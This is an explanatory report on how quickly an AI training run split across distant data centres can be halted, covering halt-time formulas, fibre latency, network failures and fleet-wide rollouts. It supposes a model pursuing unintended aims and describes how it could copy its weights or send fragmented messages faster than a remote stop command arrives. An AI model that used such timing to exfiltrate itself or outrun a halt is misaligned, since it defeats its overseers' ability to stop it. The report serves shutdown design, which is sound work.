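# How quickly an AI training run spread across distant sites can be halted in an emergency

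## What has to happen for a training run on many sites to stop

An AI training run is the computation, often months long, that turns a very large collection of text and other data into a working model. Ending a run early when it takes place inside one data centre involves only one building. Some developers now divide a run among data centres in different cities or states. The whole run then ends only after a stop command has reached every site and the machines there have acted on it.

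People want to be able to halt a training run quickly and reliably if something goes wrong, such as the model turning out to pursue aims its developers did not intend, or someone misusing it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "shutdownability". They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates the distant sites, from decentralised training, in which contributors pool their computers over the internet without a coordinator. The fully peer-to-peer form of decentralised training, which nobody had achieved when they wrote, would have no central point from which to stop a run. One can calculate a halt time only for distributed training, where a single operator can reach every site.

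### Training steps and the exchange between sites

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them in repeated steps. In each step, the machines process a batch of data, work out which direction to move every weight so that the model performs better (the gradient), and update the weights. When several sites share a run, the simplest arrangement is data parallelism, in which each site has a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the batch. Each site therefore arrives at a different gradient, and the sites have to combine their results. Otherwise the copies drift apart, and the developer ends up with several models that have each learned from a fraction of the data. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) point out in *CrossPipe* that most other ways of dividing the work need an exchange at every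 layer of the model, which is too much traffic for a long link. The exception is pipeline parallelism, which places different layers at different sites, and which they prefer for runs on a handful of data centres.

In synchronous training, the sites exchange gradients at every step, apply the same combined update to every copy of the model so that the copies stay identical, and begin the next step together. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that when any part of the process is slow, the remaining GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) sit idle until it finishes.

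In low-communication training, each site updates its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges with the other sites. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each of M sites trains for H steps and then compares its weights with those it started from. If θₘ(t) stands for the weights at site m after step t, the combined result is Δ = (1/M) Σ [θₘ(t − H) − θₘ(t)], and a second optimiser treats Δ as one large gradient for the shared model. Exchanging only once every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H. INTELLECT-1, which contributors on several continents trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version in which sites don't wait for each other. A coordinating program called the syncer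 merges whatever the sites have ready, and if one site fails, the others carry on.

### Why developers use several sites, and which ones have done it

Training runs are spread across sites mainly because of electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well above 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places on a grid can supply that much to one customer. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that US requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. It also quotes the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, as saying that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". A few hundred megawatts in each of many places is easier to find. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also gives power and space as the reason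 for linking its data centres. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts energy supply first, ahead of keeping private data on a company's premises and using leased chips scattered across several regions.

Multi-site training is not inevitable. Every long link between sites is one more thing that can fail, and Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single campus for as long as they can get enough power for it. Crusoe, a data-centre company, claims its Wyoming campus could grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts.

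The clearest 2026 example of an actual run is Google's training of a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can roughly manage, but it doesn't give the distances. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model in two data centres about 1,000 km apart, with some 1,500 GPUs in each, and kept over 96% of the throughput it had measured at a single site. Dai and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment, with 64 Huawei chips in three data centres and 120 km links.

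Less is known about the big commercial models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in several data centres each, but Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between them are not public. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles (24 km) from each other and another about 50 miles (80 km) away. These distances give an idea of the scale, but they don't show which sites shared a run.

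Companies have also announced links between sites without reporting that anyone has trained a named model on them. The longest are Microsoft's, which use dedicated fibre to let its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire, work on one job. Microsoft describes what the network makes possible but mentions no completed run across the two sites. In July 2026, the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two sites run by WhiteFiber, 52 miles (84 km) apart, into one cluster. Its press release reports bandwidth and delay but no training run. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for such links, and calls the technology "(almost) here".

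Training has been demonstrated across two sites 1,000 km apart and, with low-communication methods, across four regions. Someone designing a halt today for a run across dozens of sites would be working from projections.

### What "halted" can mean

An operator who reports that a run has halted may mean that the weights have stopped changing, that the machines have stopped computing, or that the sites have no power and no outgoing traffic. A halt time cannot be interpreted without knowing which of these it refers to.

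When weight updates end, the model stops learning, but the machines may still be computing as much as before. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large run to go into synthetic data and reinforcement-learning rollouts, in which the model attempts tasks to produce training material. These rollouts can continue after the last update.

Under low-communication training there is a further trap, because every site updates a copy of its own and freezing the shared model does not freeze the copies. Take the syncer of Decoupled DiLoCo. It runs on ordinary processors, away from the AI chips, and looks like a natural place for a stop switch. But in the algorithm that Douillard, Rush and colleagues publish, a site never waits for the syncer, and it leaves its training loop only when a step count that it receives from the syncer passes the planned total. Switch off the syncer and that count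 freezes. On a literal reading of the algorithm, the sites would then go on training their separate copies with no end point at all. (A production system presumably has other ways to end a job.)

In one kind of stop, the chips do no further computation for either training or rollouts, so the model can neither learn nor act. Its weights stay in memory, and the power and network stay on, so anyone with sufficient access can resume the run or copy the model. This is probably the right kind of stop for an ordinary fault, because the run is easy to restart.

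Cutting off a site's power and outgoing traffic stops its machines and erases the weights in working memory, but a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) survives on disk. The host computers beside the AI chips have to lose power too. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site copies the updated model into the hosts' memory after every step, so cutting power to the chips alone would leave a complete, current copy of that site's model on a running machine.

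Cutting network traffic keeps the weights from leaving and stops the model from acting over the network, but computation can continue at each site. Cutting power ends the computation but doesn't bring back data that has already left.

### The chain of delays

The same sequence of events leads to each kind of stop. A person or a monitoring program notices a sign of danger. A person or a program decides to halt. The command travels to each site, which takes the signal time, and the site carries it out, which takes the local stop time. Hence:

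**halt time = detection + decision + the largest value, over all sites, of (signal time + local stop time)**

The time needed to halt a run is the time to detect the emergency, plus the time to decide to stop, plus the delay at the slowest site. Only the slowest site's delay counts because the commands go out to all sites at once and the run has not halted until the last site stops. An average over the sites would hide how long that site takes.

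To find how long the whole run takes to stop, one adds each site's signal time to its local stop time and then takes the largest sum. In an invented example, a nearby site receives the command after 5 milliseconds and needs 3 seconds to stop, while a distant one receives it after 40 milliseconds and needs 1 second. The nearby site finishes after 3.005 seconds and the distant one after 1.04, so a faster line to the distant site would not stop the run any sooner. Adding the longest signal time to the longest local stop time gives 3.04 seconds, which is a safe upper limit but not the actual time for either site.

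Adding sites makes a time limit harder to meet, even if no single site gets slower. If each site overruns the limit in 1% of attempts, independently of the others, a run on two sites overruns in about 2% of halts, and a run on 23 sites in about 21% (1 − 0.99²³). If a site never receives the command, the run never fully halts unless that site stops for some other reason, such as a permission to compute that expires unless renewed.

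The formula gives the time when the last site stops. The operator learns of it later, because each site has to send a message back once it has stopped. The operator's wait for confirmation, counted from the decision to stop, is the largest value over all sites of (signal time + local stop time + return time). If messages take equally long in both directions, this sum includes the signal time twice.

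An operator cannot treat a site's silence as confirmation that it has stopped. The syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo leaves a site out of a merge if it has not reported in time, whether it has failed or is only slow. An operator who watched only the merges could not tell a stopped site from one that was still training behind a broken link. A site that has lost power cannot report the loss, so confirmation of that kind of stop has to come from equipment on a separate power supply.

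### The example run

To put numbers into the formula, we need a run whose layout is known, and developers seldom publish theirs. A hypothetical run designed by Epoch AI can serve as the example, though Epoch AI thinks the particular power plants it chose probably could not provide so much capacity to data centres.

The design starts from 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Philadelphia to Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A hypothetical data centre stands near each plant, and a ring of fibre with a total length of 4,800 km connects them. In two cases, the coordinates in Epoch AI's list place a pair of plants within about a kilometre of each other, but Epoch AI counts them as separate sites. Together the sites draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 51,000 racks of 72 GPUs, or about 3.7 million GPUs. The smallest site, near Rockford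 in Illinois, would hold about 110,000.

How long a training step can take depends on the amount of data. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Extrapolating from published research, it estimates that making batches larger than 1.1 billion tokens adds little. With batches of that size, the run needs about 1.8 million steps. For it to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each step can take at most 4.8 seconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 5.

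Training is synchronous, with the sites exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds for each exchange so that the whole run lengthens by at most 5%. With links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, it estimates that an exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, of which about 190 are spent transmitting the gradients and only 24 are travel time around the ring. A stop command is only a few bytes long, so it would take almost no time to transmit, but it would still need the 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.

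These figures also show that how fast a halt must be depends on what it is meant to stop. At 4.8 seconds a step, a halt that takes a full minute lets through 12 or 13 more weight updates out of 1.8 million, which matters very little if the only worry is what the model might learn next. But a minute is more than enough time to copy the model to a neighbouring site. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights come to about 1.15 petabits, which one of the dedicated links could carry in about a fifth of a second. Copying them over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take some 32 hours, although a model that was acting over that connection, rather than copying itself, would need to send very little data.

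## Calculating the shortest possible signal time

A stop command can't reach a distant site before light could. The shortest possible signal time over a given path is the propagation delay, which is the path's length divided by the signal's speed along it. Better network equipment can bring the signal time closer to this limit but not below it.

### From distance to delay

Light in a vacuum covers 299,792 km in a second, so it needs about 3.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each kilometre. It travels more slowly in glass. The refractive index of a material, n, is the speed of light in a vacuum, c, divided by its speed in that material. For the glass in ordinary optical fibre n is about 1.47, which makes the signal speed about 204,000 km per second and the delay 4.9 microseconds per km. For a path of length L:

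**propagation delay = L × n / c**

Engineers usually round the signal delay in fibre up to 5 microseconds per km. Epoch AI does the same and gets 4,800 × 5 = 24,000 microseconds, or 24 milliseconds, for the example run. The unrounded figure gives 23.5 milliseconds, a difference that matters only to someone who needs a strict lower limit.

Hollow-core fibre has a channel of air or another gas where ordinary fibre has solid glass. Thin-walled glass tubes around the channel reflect the light back into it, so the signal travels almost entirely through gas, whose refractive index is barely above 1. Mediasat's *China Sets Distance Record for Hollow-Core Fiber Transmission* (2026) describes a test in which China Telecom, the fibre maker YOFC and the equipment maker ZTE sent data over 1,007 km of hollow-core fibre. The one-way trip took 3.43 milliseconds, compared with about 5 in ordinary fibre.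 That is 3.4 microseconds per km, 2% more than in a vacuum.

Published estimates of the reduction in delay differ slightly. *When Less is More* (Tornatore, 2026) gives 30%, and Microsoft gives about 33%. Microsoft also advertises "up to 47% faster" transmission, which is equivalent to a reduction of up to 32%, because a signal that travels 47% faster arrives in 1/1.47, or 68%, of the time.

| Path | Length | Vacuum | Hollow-core fibre | Ordinary fibre |
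|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring cities | 100 km | 0.33 ms | 0.34 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Distant regions of one country | 1,000 km | 3.3 ms | 3.4 ms | 5 ms |
| Example run, full length of fibre | 4,800 km | 16 ms | 16.3 ms | 24 ms |
| Atlantic crossing | 6,600 km | 22 ms | 22.4 ms | 33 ms |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 ms | 68 ms | 100 ms |

All times are one-way, in milliseconds. The Atlantic row is for a cable about as long as MAREA, which runs from Virginia to northern Spain. The hollow-core column uses the speed from the Chinese test for every distance, although the longest link in that test was about 1,000 km.

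Even the longest of these delays is short by human standards. A person waiting for a warning light with a finger on the button takes about 200 milliseconds to press it once the light comes on, and in that time a signal in ordinary fibre could travel halfway round the Earth and back.

### Cable length and map distance

The L in the formula is the length of the cable, which is usually longer than the straight line on a map and never shorter. Epoch AI expects its fibre to run underground along major highways, which bend. The map distance is still useful for checking other people's figures. If a reported signal time is shorter than light would need to travel the straight line, it must be a mistake, most likely in the clocks.

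In the example run, the fibre route between two sites could be nearly twice as long as the straight line between them. According to the coordinates in Epoch AI's list, the two most distant sites, near Rockford in Illinois and Sayreville in New Jersey, are about 1,250 km apart in a straight line. Light would cover that distance in 4.2 milliseconds in a vacuum and 6.2 milliseconds in a perfectly straight fibre. But the sites are on a 4,800 km ring, where the shorter way round between two sites can be up to 2,400 km. Without the exact route, the only safe figure for a command between Rockford and Sayreville is 12 milliseconds. Real networks add further delay through detours and congestion.

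### Where hollow-core fibre is in use

Companies run hollow-core fibre commercially, but mostly over short distances. According to Fierce Network's *AWS wants more hollow core fiber than it can get*, Amazon's cloud division AWS uses it to connect about 10 data centres, all within metropolitan areas, so that buildings can be farther apart without adding delay. Franco's *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km* reports that buildings can be about 90 km apart with hollow-core fibre, compared with 60 km with ordinary fibre.

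Microsoft reports that it has had hollow-core fibre links in production in several of its cloud regions since 2023. The length of fibre in use is less clear. TechSpot reports that about 1,200 km carry live traffic, but RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* describes the same 1,200 km as fibre that Microsoft tested. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in 2024 that the company would add 15,000 km within 24 months.

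YOFC operates a link between the Shenzhen and Hong Kong stock exchanges with a round-trip time of under one millisecond. Global Times' *China completes world’s 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* reports more than 10 commercial and pilot projects in Asia, Europe and elsewhere.

The obstacle to using hollow-core fibre is manufacturing. Matt Rehder, who runs AWS's core network, told Fierce Network that yields are very poor, especially for strands long enough to join distant data centres, and that the signal needs 10 to 20% more amplifiers than in ordinary fibre. He still expects new long routes to use hollow-core fibre eventually. *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) reports on a new link between data centres by the Hong Kong operator HKT, but also cites analysts at CRU Group, who think adoption at scale is years away.

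*AWS 導入空心光纖應對 AI 挑戰 目標百萬晶片毫秒同步* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, puts the price of hollow-core fibre at about $600 per metre, compared with a few dollars for ordinary fibre. If that price held over a long route, 4,800 km would cost about $2.9 billion, seven times Epoch AI's estimate for the example run's entire network, and would take less than 8 milliseconds off the longest trip. Tornatore finds that replacing only selected links captures much of the benefit in several kinds of network. For a halt, the links worth replacing would be those on the route to the site that stops last.

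Microwave radio is a cheaper way to send a few bytes at nearly the speed of light. A chain of towers, each within sight of the next, relays the signal through the air, which slows it by less than 0.1% compared with a vacuum. Trading firms have used such chains between Chicago and New Jersey for years, because the towers can follow a nearly straight line while cables go around obstacles. A microwave signal would take a little over 4 milliseconds to travel from Rockford to Sayreville. Microwave links carry far too little data for exchanging gradients, but a stop command needs almost no capacity. Heavy rain can interrupt the links, so an operator would also want a fibre path.

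### Where to put the trigger

The trigger is whatever issues the stop command, such as an operator's console or a computer running a monitoring program. Suppose first that the example run's sites stood along a single line of fibre 4,800 km long. A command from a trigger at one end would take up to 24 milliseconds to reach the other sites. A trigger in the middle would be at most 2,400 km from any site, so its command would take at most 12 milliseconds. Moving the trigger to the middle therefore saves more time than replacing all the fibre with hollow-core fibre, which would only cut the 24 milliseconds to about 16.

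Evidence of danger may also have to travel to the trigger. If the first sign appears at one end of the line and the trigger is at the other, the report takes 24 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes another 24 to go back, for a total of 48. With the trigger in the middle, each trip takes 12 milliseconds, for a total of 24. In the halt-time formula, the report's travel time is part of detection and only the command's is signal time, so a specification that limited signal time alone would leave out half of this delay.

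A trigger in the middle of the line adds no delay, even compared with a direct warning from one end to the other. The direct warning would have to pass through the middle anyway, so both routes take 24 milliseconds.

On the ring that Epoch AI describes, a command can travel in both directions at once, so it reaches every site within 12 milliseconds, wherever the trigger is. A report and a command together take at most 24 milliseconds. These limits hold only while the ring is intact. If someone cuts the cable right beside the trigger, the command has to go the long way round to reach the site next door. With 23 equal links, that would be about 4,600 km, or 23 milliseconds. A designer who has to guarantee a limit should calculate it for a broken ring, which is a line.

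The halt command may also come from outside the network. An operator in San Francisco is about 4,100 km from the New Jersey sites in a straight line, so a command sent through ordinary fibre takes at least 20 milliseconds to reach them, however well the developer has arranged the sites.

### What a remote command cannot do

In the worst case on the line, a command from the other end reaches a site at least 48 milliseconds after the first sign of danger there. Faster computers at the trigger would not shorten this delay.

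A site can send a lot of data in that time. Suppose a program at the far end starts sending the model's weights to a neighbouring site over one of the example run's 6-petabit-per-second links. In 48 milliseconds the link could carry about 290 terabits, a quarter of the model, and no operator at the other end of the line could prevent it. A trigger in the middle of the line would halve the loss to about an eighth of the model.

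The limit applies only to commands that respond to news from elsewhere. Equipment at the site could act sooner, because it can respond to what it observes there without waiting for a signal. A site can also follow instructions it received in advance, such as to stop at a certain time or to stop unless someone renews its permission to compute. But it can't react to something visible only from outside. If the danger shows up only when someone compares several sites, for instance because each is sending out a small, innocent-looking part of a larger message, the evidence has to travel before anyone can act on it.

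For most other emergencies the propagation delay is tiny. In the example run 24 milliseconds is half a percent of one training step.

### Why some forms of training keep sites close together

Even apart from emergency stops, developers want short propagation delays, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from another site. Some forms of training lose so much time this way that developers keep the sites within about 100 km of each other, which also keeps the signal time of a stop command low.

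The clearest figures come from Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*. All of them work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, including hollow-core fibre for Microsoft. They simulated the training of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 13 and 175 billion parameters, split between two data centres. They varied the distance from 0.3 to 1,000 km and compared ordinary with hollow-core fibre. The simulations used up to 8,192 GPUs of two generations, NVIDIA's A100 and the newer H100, which is about three times as fast. They treated each data centre as one large processor and assumed no congestion or switch delay, so that the results would mainly reflect the link between the sites.

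In the simulated runs, the sites exchange gradients layer by layer while the chips keep computing. An exchange adds no time to the run as long as it finishes before the computation does. Each message takes M/B + D/v, where M is its size, B the bandwidth, D the distance and v the signal speed. Papavasileiou and colleagues put the typical message at 1 to 100 megabytes. At their usual bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second, even the largest takes 1 millisecond to transmit, while travelling through 1,000 km of ordinary fibre adds 5 milliseconds. More bandwidth therefore helps little. When they doubled it in a smaller configuration, the share of time spent computing rose by at most 0.66%.

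Below 10 km, the chips computed almost without interruption on either kind of fibre. Beyond that, they spent more of their time waiting as the distance grew. Hollow-core fibre helped most between 10 and 100 km, the range the paper recommends for two-site training. At 1,000 km, training the larger model on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km with ordinary fibre, and about 17 times as long with hollow-core. On the slower A100s, it took only about 4 times as long with ordinary fibre, because slower chips leave more time for each exchange to finish in the background.

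The 26-fold slowdown for H100s is hard to reconcile with the 4-fold slowdown for A100s. If an H100 is three times as fast as an A100 and both lose almost nothing at 0.3 km, then at 1,000 km the H100s would take about twice as long per step as the A100s. Yet according to the paper, H100 clusters still finish each step sooner. Whatever the exact multiple, delay slows training more as distance grows and chips get faster.

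Epoch AI reached a much more favourable conclusion about runs that span thousands of kilometres, mainly because the sites in its design wait for each other only once per step. If they had to wait for data to circle the ring once for each of, say, 100 layers, travel alone would take 2.4 seconds per step rather than 24 milliseconds.

Two other assumptions also make the results differ. Papavasileiou and colleagues calculate computing times from the chips' theoretical peak speed, while Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 30% of it. At 30% of peak, chips would take more than three times as long to compute each layer, which leaves more time for the exchange to finish without delaying training. Epoch AI also assumes links with about 7,500 times the bandwidth, which it needs because its model is about 400 times as large as the larger GPT-3 model and because all the gradients cross the network in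 one short burst. Most of the exchange time in Epoch AI's design is transmission time, whereas travel time dominates in Corning's.

Epoch AI's assumption about how often sites exchange gradients seems the better guide to what developers can do over long distances. NVIDIA's 1,000 km run lost very little throughput, so a slowdown of 4 times or more is avoidable at that distance. The Corning result applies when a developer spreads a run over a long link without changing how often the sites communicate.

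Anyone estimating the signal time for an undisclosed run can therefore start from the training method. Sites that exchange gradients at every layer are probably within 100 km of each other, and a stop command needs about half a millisecond to cross that distance in fibre. Sites that exchange gradients once every few seconds could be as far apart as those in the example run. Low-communication training sets no practical limit on distance, so it is safest to assume the full 100 milliseconds a signal needs to reach the other side of the Earth.

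## Adding the delays of real networks

A stop command rarely travels as fast as physics allows, because cables take detours, switches need time to handle the command, and other traffic delays it. On a healthy network, the command takes roughly twice the minimum time for a straight fibre. Sometimes a packet (the unit in which networks carry data) is lost or a cable breaks, and a failure at the wrong moment can add minutes.

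### How real delays compare with the speed of light

In *Towards a Speed of Light Internet*, Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2015) measured how much slower the internet is than the speed of light allows. They fetched the text of the front pages of 28,000 popular websites from 186 locations on PlanetLab, a research network of well-connected computers. For each of 2.9 million fetches, they calculated how long light in a vacuum would take to travel straight to the web server and back. The median fetch took 35.4 times that long, and a fifth took more than 100 times as long. In *Why Is the Internet so Slow?!*, Bozkurt, Aguirre and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with new data from 102 locations and found a median of 36.5 times.

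Most of that time is spent looking up the server's address, opening a connection, asking for the page and receiving it in instalments, each of which usually takes at least one round trip. A ping, a small test message that the far computer returns at once, took only 3.1 times the light-speed minimum in the second study. The ping is the fairer comparison for a stop command, provided the connection is already open.

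An operator does better to keep a connection to every site open all the time, because setting up a new one delays the command. Bozkurt and colleagues measured about two ping times for looking up the address, one for opening the connection and about three for setting up encryption. The command itself then takes half a ping time to arrive, which makes 6.5 ping times instead of the 0.5 needed over an open connection. With a ping time of 30 milliseconds, that is 195 milliseconds instead of 15. Newer encryption software needs one ping time for its set-up, which would bring the total down to 135 milliseconds.

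The lower speed of light in glass explains part of the factor of 3.1. The remaining factor of 2.1 gives a rule of thumb: the one-way time is roughly 2.1 times the straight-line distance divided by the speed of light in fibre. For the two most distant sites of the example run, 1,250 km apart, this gives 12.9 milliseconds over the ordinary internet. PlanetLab's connections were better than most. The median ping between small measuring devices that volunteers mainly keep at home took 7.2 to 11.6 times the light-speed minimum, so an operator who triggers a halt from a home connection should expect a longer delay.

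Cloud and network companies publish round-trip times for their own networks, and these agree fairly well with the rule. Each ratio in the table is the published time divided by the round-trip time over a straight fibre, calculated from approximate distances.

| Route | Round trip | Ratio to straight fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois to Virginia (Microsoft) | 19–20 ms | about 2 |
| Virginia to California (Microsoft) | 70–74 ms | about 1.9 |
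| New York to London (Verizon) | 70 ms | about 1.3 |

Microsoft gives median round-trip times between its cloud regions, measured every minute over the 30 days to 29 June 2025. Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* gives monthly averages, and those used here are for October 2026. Half the round-trip time is the one-way time if both directions take equally long. Based on Microsoft's figures, a halt command from the operator in San Francisco would take about 36 milliseconds to reach a site in New Jersey, compared with a minimum of 20.

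### What lengthens the trip

Cables account for only some of the detour. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) examined a map of 540 long-distance fibre conduits in the United States. The median conduit was 20% longer than the straight line between its ends. Most pairs of places have no direct conduit, and the shortest route through several conduits was 32% longer than the straight line in the median case and 86% longer in the worst twentieth of cases.

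Traffic often doesn't take the shortest route, though. Network companies prefer cheap routes to short ones, and some add spools of extra fibre to a link so they can sell different grades of service. Bozkurt and colleagues tested the conduits that had servers of one large company near both ends. Only 124 of 552 tests, counting each direction separately, came within 25% or half a millisecond of the time the conduit's length implied. For example, the round trip between Salt Lake City and Phoenix should have taken 9.25 milliseconds but took 15.1. Even servers in the same area were sometimes 10 to 30 milliseconds apart.

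On Internet2, a research network in the United States, the delay was typically about 2% above the minimum for the fibre's length. An operator with dedicated fibre, as in the example run, can therefore get close to the minimum delay for the route.

Routes also change without notice. The round trip between Singapore and Sydney on Verizon's network rose from 93 milliseconds in August 2026 to 176 in October, above the company's own target of 150. Microsoft's figure for central India to Virginia rose from 187 milliseconds in June 2024 to 241 a year later. Neither company gives a cause. A broken undersea cable could produce such a jump, or a commercial decision to reroute traffic could.

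An idle switch or router takes between a microsecond and a few tens of microseconds to forward a short packet, so 20 of them add less than a millisecond. Firewalls and other equipment that inspects traffic in software can add several milliseconds.

Queues are more of a problem. When packets arrive at a switch faster than it can send them on, it stores the excess, and a stop command must wait for the packets ahead of it. On the internet this wait is usually short. In PlanetLab measurements from 2016, Bozkurt and colleagues sent 30 pings over each connection, and the second-slowest ping typically took only 1.1% longer than the fastest. At peak hours, round trips between home users and nearby servers typically varied by about 9 milliseconds in the central United States and 25 milliseconds in Great Britain.

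Training traffic is less even than this, because all the sites send their gradients at about the same time. As Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScaleAcross*, routers can also put several huge flows on one path while another is nearly empty, because they usually spread traffic over parallel paths by a fixed calculation on each packet's addresses and port numbers. A command on the crowded path has to wait.

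The longest queue may be inside the sending computer. In an emulated training run by Inam and colleagues, each batch produced about 312 megabytes of gradients, and the links carried about 800 megabits per second. If the training program had placed a stop command behind one batch's gradients on the same connection, the command would have waited about 3 seconds. In the example run, where the links are millions of times faster, the same mistake would delay the command by up to 190 milliseconds. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also mentions delays of several seconds from variation in long-distance links, but doesn't give a measurement.

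Packet loss is rare on a good network. Verizon delivered 99.995% of its test packets in North America in October 2026, so one in 20,000 was lost. At that rate, about one halt in 870 would lose at least one of the 23 commands that the example run needs. But losses come in bursts, when a queue overflows or a link fails, and an emergency may coincide with a burst, when the loss rate is higher than this average.

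When a stop command is lost, the delay depends on how long the sender waits before resending it. Most internet software uses TCP, a protocol that resends a packet if the receiver doesn't acknowledge it. In a long stream of data, the packets that arrive after the missing one reveal the gap within about one round trip. But a stop command is often the last packet, so the sender has to wait for a timer to run out. Under the internet standard, this wait should be at least one second, while the Linux operating system waits about 200 milliseconds plus the round-trip time. The wait doubles after each failure, so a command that gets through on the fifth attempt arrives about 3 seconds late on Linux and 15 seconds late under the standard.

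Routing around a broken link can take much longer. Routers have to detect the break and agree on another path. They exchange path information through a protocol called BGP, which by default sends a message every 60 seconds to confirm that a connection is working and treats a neighbour as unreachable after 180 seconds without one. Inam and colleagues tested this on two data centres emulated in software, with a round trip of 22 milliseconds. They broke a path by discarding every packet on it. Traffic resumed after about 180 seconds with the default timers, and after about 110 milliseconds when the routers exchanged a short message every 10 milliseconds and treated three missed messages as a failure.

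The 180 seconds apply to a silent failure, in which the equipment still appears to work. When someone cuts a fibre, the router at the end usually detects the loss of light within milliseconds. An operator also has to plan for silent failures, but using the fast timers only requires configuration. If no other path exists, the site stays cut off until someone repairs the fault. Google Cloud's *Cloud locations* page says that automation has cut the time to deal with an outage from hours to minutes.

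| Cause | Typical addition, one way | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect route | 2% on dedicated fibre, about 100% on the internet | 42 ms more after a route change |
| Switches and routers | Less than 1 ms | Several ms |
| Queues | Less than 1 ms | 3 s behind a batch of gradients |
| Lost packets | None | 3 to 15 s after four losses |
| Link failure | None, or 0.1 s with fast detection | 180 s, or hours without another path |

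The additions for an indirect route are relative to the fibre's length in the first case and to the straight-line distance in the second.

### Passing the command to every rack

After the command reaches a site, it still has to reach the machines. If one server contacted them in turn and needed 10 microseconds to send each message, it would take about half a second to send one to each of the 51,000 racks in the example run.

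A distribution tree shortens this. The first server sends the command to 100 others, each of which passes it on to 100 more, so it reaches 10,000 recipients after two levels and a million after three. If each server sends to k recipients, reaching N machines takes log N / log k levels, rounded up. For 51,000 racks and 100 recipients per server, the result is 2.35, so the tree needs three levels. Sending then takes at most 3 × 100 × 10 microseconds, or 3 milliseconds, plus perhaps a millisecond of processing at each level.

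It makes sense to use the first level of the tree for the long-distance trips, with one message to each of the 23 sites. The average site has about 2,200 racks, which two more levels can easily reach. In the halt-time formula, the first level counts as signal time and the other two as local stop time. If every server needs its own copy of the command, the average site has about 40,000 recipients (at 18 servers per rack), and the tree needs a fourth level.

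Trees have two weaknesses. The first is that if a server near the top fails, the command doesn't reach anything below it, which could be a whole site. Giving each server two possible senders largely solves this. The second is that in a large fleet, some machine is almost always slow. If one rack controller in 10,000 is frozen for a second when the command arrives, about five of the 51,000 controllers will be frozen during a full halt, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The halt then takes a second longer, however fast the tree is.

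### How long it has taken to change a worldwide fleet

Internet companies regularly send a single change to all their servers, and some have published how long this takes. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, by Chunqiang Tang and colleagues, describes an early example, the system Facebook used in 2015. A change took about 4.5 seconds to pass through a three-level tree to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents. At the speed of light, the trip would have taken about a tenth of a second. Before that, the change spent about ten minutes in automatic tests on a small number of servers and about 10 seconds in the software that stored it and picked it up.

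Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has a configuration system that updates its whole network within seconds. According to the company's report on its outage of 5 December 2025, engineers sent out a change at 08:47 that made many servers return errors, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. They began to reverse it at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal by 09:12. Sending out the change and reversing it each took about a minute at most, but the engineers needed more than 20 minutes to find the cause and decide what to do. The faulty change was itself a kill switch, used on a type of firewall rule where nobody had tried it before.

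Google's outage of 12 June 2025 is the closest parallel to an emergency halt, because Google ended it with a switch that disabled part of a program everywhere. The program, Service Control, checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are allowed. A record with blank fields entered its database, spread around the world within seconds and crashed the program in every region. According to Google's incident report, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The switch, which Google calls a red button, was ready to go out about 25 minutes into the outage and had reached every region after about 40. Most regions then recovered, but the one in Iowa needed up to 2 hours 40 minutes, because many copies of the program restarted at once and overloaded the database.

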